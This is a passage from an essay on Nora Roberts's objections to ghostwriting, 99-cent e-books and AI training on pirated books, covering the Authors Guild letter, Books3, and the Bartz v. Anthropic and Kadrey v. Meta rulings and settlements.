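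The complaint about ghostwriting differs from the one about plagiarism, because the real author has agreed to the arrangement and been paid. The person wronged is the reader, who believes she is buying the work of the author named on the cover. On that basis, the Nancy Drew books are a less clear-cut case than Roberts suggests, since many children must have believed that Carolyn Keene, the invented author, was real. Roberts's answer, when discussing novels still published under the name of the late V.C. Andrews, was that everyone knows "(or should)" that Andrews didn't write them.

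She applied the same reasoning to sales of old e-books. On closed websites, authors sell novels that have stopped earning, and buyers reissue them as new work with a new title page. Roberts cited an offer of historical romances at five for $1,000. *Whiskey Tango Foxtrot* quotes at length a commenter called Frost, who asked how this could be a scam when every traditional publisher buys rights and adds its own cover. But a traditional publisher doesn't usually change the author's name and pass an old novel off as a new one, a practice that could easily lead a reader to buy the same book twice.

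### The argument over 99-cent books

Roberts also thought that large numbers of cheap books hurt honest self-published authors. Scammers could put out a 99-cent book every week, readers came to expect that price, and writers who had spent months on a novel had to match it to be noticed. One commenter thanked her on behalf of authors who felt forced to charge 99 cents for a book that had cost over $3,000 to edit and produce. Even if such an author kept the whole price, she would need more than 3,000 sales to get her money back.

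Other self-published authors resented the attack on cheap books. In the comments on *Blowback*, two of them answered a reader who had called such books "crap", which Roberts had not done. One explained that free and 99-cent books had been a marketing tool since independent publishing began, and that a low price was no guide to the quality of the writing. The other charged 99 cents for short pieces from anthologies because $2.99 seemed too much for "a lunchtime escape". But Roberts's campaign did put some readers off cheap books. One who commented on her *Let Me Address This* resolved to give up free and 99-cent books altogether, which would hurt the people she was trying to defend.

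Roberts then clarified that she had nothing against using one cheap book to attract readers to the rest, and that her own publisher regularly discounted one of her books for a day. She objected to scammers who flooded the market and to readers who pestered writers for free books. A reader had asked one self-published author, on the day her novel came out, when it would be free. Roberts recommended libraries and second-hand shops instead, since someone has already paid the author for those copies. When she learned that libraries are much harder to use in many other countries, she exempted readers there from her criticism.

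### Can anyone write a book a week?

Roberts didn't believe self-published authors who said they could write a book a week. "Nobody writes that fast," she replied to a commenter on *Readers are Amazing*, and said that a week wasn't enough even for the first draft of a full-length book.

To write a 55,000-word category romance every week, an author would have to write about 7,900 words a day, with no days off. If Roberts's 23 novels from 1982 to 1984 were all that length, she averaged about 1,150 words a day, or a book every seven weeks, even counting the old manuscripts she revised. The book-a-week pace is almost seven times as fast.

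So she has good reason to doubt anyone who claims to do it week after week, with time for revision and professional editing. But "nobody" goes too far as a statement about first drafts. Writing 7,900 words in an eight-hour day means a little under 1,000 an hour, which is exhausting but possible for a fast typist who already knows the story. The pace required also depends on the book's length, as Roberts recognised when she asked whether these books ran to more than 100 pages. A 100-page book would take only about 4,200 words a day.

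Speed is also poor evidence of ghostwriting, as Roberts knows from experience. She complained in *Zombie Ghosts* that every few months someone on social media suggests she uses ghostwriters. She has repeatedly denied it: "I write my own books. All of them."

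## Permission and payment in her objection to AI training

In July 2023 Roberts signed an open letter from the Authors Guild to the heads of companies that were training AI models on books without asking or paying the authors. Training adjusts a model by having it predict large amounts of text, which the company has to copy. Roberts objected to the lack of both permission and payment in two statements that year, one supporting the letter and one to CNN.

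### The Authors Guild letter

The Guild announced the letter on 18 July and addressed it to the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI, IBM and Microsoft. Nearly 8,000 authors had signed by then, according to an NPR report, Michigan Public's *Thousands of authors urge AI companies to stop using work without permission*. By late September the Authors Guild (2023) counted more than 15,000 writers and supporters. They asked the companies to:

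- get permission before using copyrighted work in AI programs;
- pay writers fairly for past and continuing use in those programs;
- pay writers fairly for the use of their work in AI output, whether or not the output breaks current law.

The last demand goes beyond existing copyright law. The signers defended it as a matter of fairness. The Associated Press' *James Patterson, Margaret Atwood among thousands of writers* quotes them calling their books "endless meals for which there has been no bill".

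They also warned of AI companies "flooding the market with mediocre, machine-written books", as quoted on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023). Full-time writers in the United States had a median income of about $23,000 in 2022, and authors' incomes had fallen by some 40% in a decade. Nearly all of that fall came before chatbots could write a passable novel, so AI didn't cause it, but the fall does show how little many authors can afford to lose.

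Roberts's statement was mainly about pay: "If writers aren't paid to write, they can't afford to write." She added that AI "can't create human stories without taking from human stories already written". Maya Shanbhag Lang, the president of the Authors Guild, demanded consent, credit and compensation. Roberts did not mention credit in her statement or in the comments CNN printed that autumn.

### 206 books in Books3

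Books3 is a dataset of more than 180,000 pirated e-books that several companies used to train early language models. In September 2023 The Atlantic published a searchable database of its contents. The magazine found 206 works by Roberts, 133 by Danielle Steel and 121 by James Patterson, as Cader (2023) noted in *Yes, AI Was Trained on Your Book*. Only Shakespeare had more works in the dataset than Roberts. She had published nearly 250 books by then, so the dataset held most of her work, unless the magazine counted some titles more than once.

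The novelist Dean Wesley Smith gave a slightly lower figure in *Nora Roberts Had 204 Books Stolen* and blamed ChatGPT. But the companies CNN connected with Books3 were Meta and Bloomberg. Meta didn't respond, while Bloomberg admitted using Books3 and promised to leave it out of future commercial versions of its model.

Roberts told CNN that the database and its use were "all kinds of wrong". In her statement, which Asmelash quoted in *These books are being used to train AI*, she also accused people of exploiting writers to "write" books, scripts and essays "because it's cheap and easy". She called on writers to unite and asked readers and viewers to stand with them. Her mention of scripts and viewers was topical, since Hollywood's screenwriters had gone on strike that summer partly to limit the use of AI.

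She does not appear to have spoken to the press about AI since. The Associated Press interviewed her in January 2025 for *Nora Roberts is happily defying genres, 250 books in*, but the published conversation covers her pen names, working hours and plans, which do not include retirement, and not AI. No report has named her as a plaintiff in a lawsuit against an AI company. The Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023 with 17 authors, including John Grisham and Jodi Picoult.

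Across her two statements, Roberts argues that companies copied the books without permission or payment and use the copies to produce cheap substitutes for writers' work. She concludes that writers are being exploited and should unite to stop it.

### Why training is not plagiarism

During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and compares the prediction with the real text. The program then adjusts the model's numerical settings to make the right answer slightly more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write sentences that appear in none of the books, though it can sometimes repeat a passage from its training text.

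The Guild reasonably objects when companies say that their models merely "read" books, because a person can read a novel without copying it. But the Guild also says that the companies copy the texts into the software and reproduce them again and again, which is misleading about what a model usually produces.

Plagiarism requires a false claim of authorship. Dailey and Serruya put their own names on novels that contained Roberts's sentences, but a company that trains a model on a Roberts novel doesn't claim to have written it. If the company has broken the law, it has infringed copyright, much like someone who sells a pirated copy under the true author's name. A person who has a chatbot write a novel and then puts their own name on it misleads readers, but the book may not contain any of Roberts's sentences.

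Roberts's choice of words fits this. She spoke of exploitation and abuse, and did not call training plagiarism in either statement. Min Jin Lee, the author of *Pachinko*, called the use of her own books "a theft".

### Permission

Nobody seriously disputes that the makers and users of Books3 failed to ask. The disagreement is over whether they needed to.

Two authors whose books had been used to train AI did not object. Ian Bogost, a writer on games and technology, published a column in The Atlantic headed "My Books Were Used to Train Meta's Generative AI. Good." According to Deseret News, he thinks successful art goes beyond what its maker planned, and an author who complains about one unexpected use undermines all the others. James Chappel, who wrote an academic book about the modern Catholic church, said he didn't "care at all", because he wanted the book to be read and to educate people.

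Roberts's complaint is that companies took copies of books. Bogost is right that authors don't get to choose what readers do with a book, but a company can't rely on a reader's freedom if it never bought the book. The cookbook writer Nik Sharma similarly told CNN that education costs money and schools buy their textbooks. Chappel can also more easily be indifferent than a novelist, since few scholars live on their royalties. Bogost and Chappel could each have consented if asked, but their consent would not have covered Roberts. In a 2023 Guild survey, 90% of the writers who responded thought they should be paid for the use of their work in training.

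*Don't train your model on my novel*, a study of copyright pages, found statements forbidding AI training in a sizeable minority of recent novels, both self-published and traditionally published. According to the study, these statements probably have no legal force.

The first major ruling on books went largely against Roberts's position on permission. Three authors had sued Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and on 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use. But he also found that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic had bought and scanned other books, and Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that Alsup accepted both the scanning and the training on those books.

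Under Alsup's ruling, a company must get its copies lawfully but doesn't need the author's permission to train on them. That supports Roberts's objection to Books3, which consists of pirated books, but leaves her without a legal objection to training on a copy that someone has paid for. She has not said whether she would object to that, though some authors wouldn't. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) called Alsup's analysis "thoughtful and well-reasoned".

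### Payment

Anthropic settled the piracy claim in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright recovery. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers about 482,000 books, and Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. Courtney Milan, who had exposed Serruya, calculated that each claimed book would receive $3,127. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces her calculation and notes that authors whose publishing contracts are still in force normally split the money equally with their publishers, which many of them resent.

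The settlement money compensates authors for piracy and is not a fee for training. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), authors gave up only their claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything Anthropic's models produce and over the company's later conduct. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, which it says it never used to train a commercially released model. Most of the authors are therefore being paid for a past wrong, while Roberts and the other signers also wanted payment for continuing use.

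Roberts may have had a stake in the settlement without doing anything, because the class included any author with a book on the list unless she opted out. But no report mentions a claim by her. Her 206 titles in Books3 don't show whether she belonged to the class, because the settlement concerns two other pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

Several appeals followed in August, two of them from law firms that wanted a share of the legal fees. The settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, still listed the week of 23 November 2026 for the first payments. Each would be about 70% of the sum due, with the rest to follow after Anthropic made its final payment into the fund.

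The second ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta*, also bears on payment. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. The evidence showed that Meta had discussed licensing books from publishers and that its staff had raised the matter with Mark Zuckerberg. In spring 2023 the company decided to train on Library Genesis instead, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour on fair use, so it owed the thirteen authors nothing for the training itself. But he rejected Meta's suggestion that making AI developers pay for copyrighted text would harm the public interest, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

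### Cheap substitutes

Roberts had told CNN that AI companies' use of books yields cheap replacements for them, and Meta won because the authors hadn't proved this. Fair use depends partly on how much the copying harms the market for the original. Chhabria thought a model could do this harm, even without repeating anyone's sentences, by producing so many competing books that human authors sell fewer. Lawyers call this market dilution. He considered Meta's use highly transformative, meaning it served a new purpose, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm.

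Publishers Weekly quoted Judge Chhabria's complaint that the thirteen writers suing Meta "never so much as mentioned" the flooding of the market in their lawsuit. Meta had produced data showing that the release of its model had not affected their sales. Chhabria expected that writers with better evidence would often win, and he stressed that his decision covered only these thirteen.

Alsup had seen no such problem, comparing AI models to student writers, who also learn from other people's books and may later compete with them. Chhabria rejected the comparison, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. A student who grows up on Roberts's novels may write a few dozen rivals to them in a lifetime, far fewer than a model could produce. But Mass Law Blog objects that dilution has no basis in the copyright statute or earlier cases, because the competing books may be lawful and quite unlike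 the originals. Anyone may write another romance about a marriage of convenience. The best answer is that the company first copied protected books in full, and a court weighing that copying can reasonably consider its effects.

Better evidence of substitution has appeared since the ruling. Coral Hart, a South African romance novelist who has written for Harlequin, used to release 10 to 12 books a year under five pen names, according to a New York Times article excerpted by Currier (2026). With AI, she published more than 200 in 2025. Wilkins (2026) calculated in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* that by the autumn of 2026 Hart had reached about 370 in some 20 months, or roughly four a week. In 2019 Roberts had doubted that anyone could write even one novel a week. Hart can now draft a novel in one sequence. She finds ChatGPT good at dialogue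 and uses Grok for the sex scenes, which Claude writes badly.

The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* reports that Hart earned six figures from the 2025 books, or between $500 and $5,000 for each of the 200 novels. Few novelists could live on one such book, but they are so cheap to make that 200 of them provide a good living. Hart also says that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a new book at least once a month, and that she knows some who employ more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up (Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes her from The Guardian). Roberts complained in 2019 of the pressure to produce books in bulk, so that pressure is older than the chatbots.

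Hart's sales make substitution more plausible, but they don't show how many of her readers would otherwise have bought a novel by someone else, which a court would want to know. Some may have read her books in addition to the others. Elizabeth Ann West, whose publishing house puts out only AI-generated novels and discloses this on Amazon, said, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine." If she is right, many readers accept these books as replacements only while they believe a person wrote them.

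Roberts is probably among the writers with least to fear from AI. Chhabria thought AI-generated books might not affect the sales of well-known authors but could "very well prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". Roberts's argument that unpaid writers can't afford to write is also much more convincing when applied to beginners than to her.

### The call to unite

Individual authors have little bargaining power over AI training. Even Roberts's 206 titles were only about one in every 900 books in Books3, and a model trained without them would hardly be worse. Mary H. K. Choi, who found one of her own novels there, called it "insultingly inconsequential" among so many thousands. But AI companies need authors as a group, so writers have a practical reason to stand up for "each other's work", as Roberts has urged.

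The Guild has proposed a collective licence, under which one organisation would negotiate fees with AI companies and distribute the money. The licence would cover past uses, but future uses only if the author opted in. This would meet the demand for both permission and payment without requiring companies to negotiate with every novelist. Hart told Agence France-Presse that nobody would switch AI off "because a bunch of authors said so", though the signers of the 2023 letter hadn't asked for that.

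In practice, authors have mostly united in court. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the Anthropic settlement have filed their own suits. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the *Kadrey* authors have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair use ruling. He had left open their separate claim that Meta distributed their books while downloading them through a file-sharing network. On 28 October 2026 he took over three more author suits against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). The first trial over Meta's use of pirated books, in a case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due to start on 3 May 2027, under an order given in PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).
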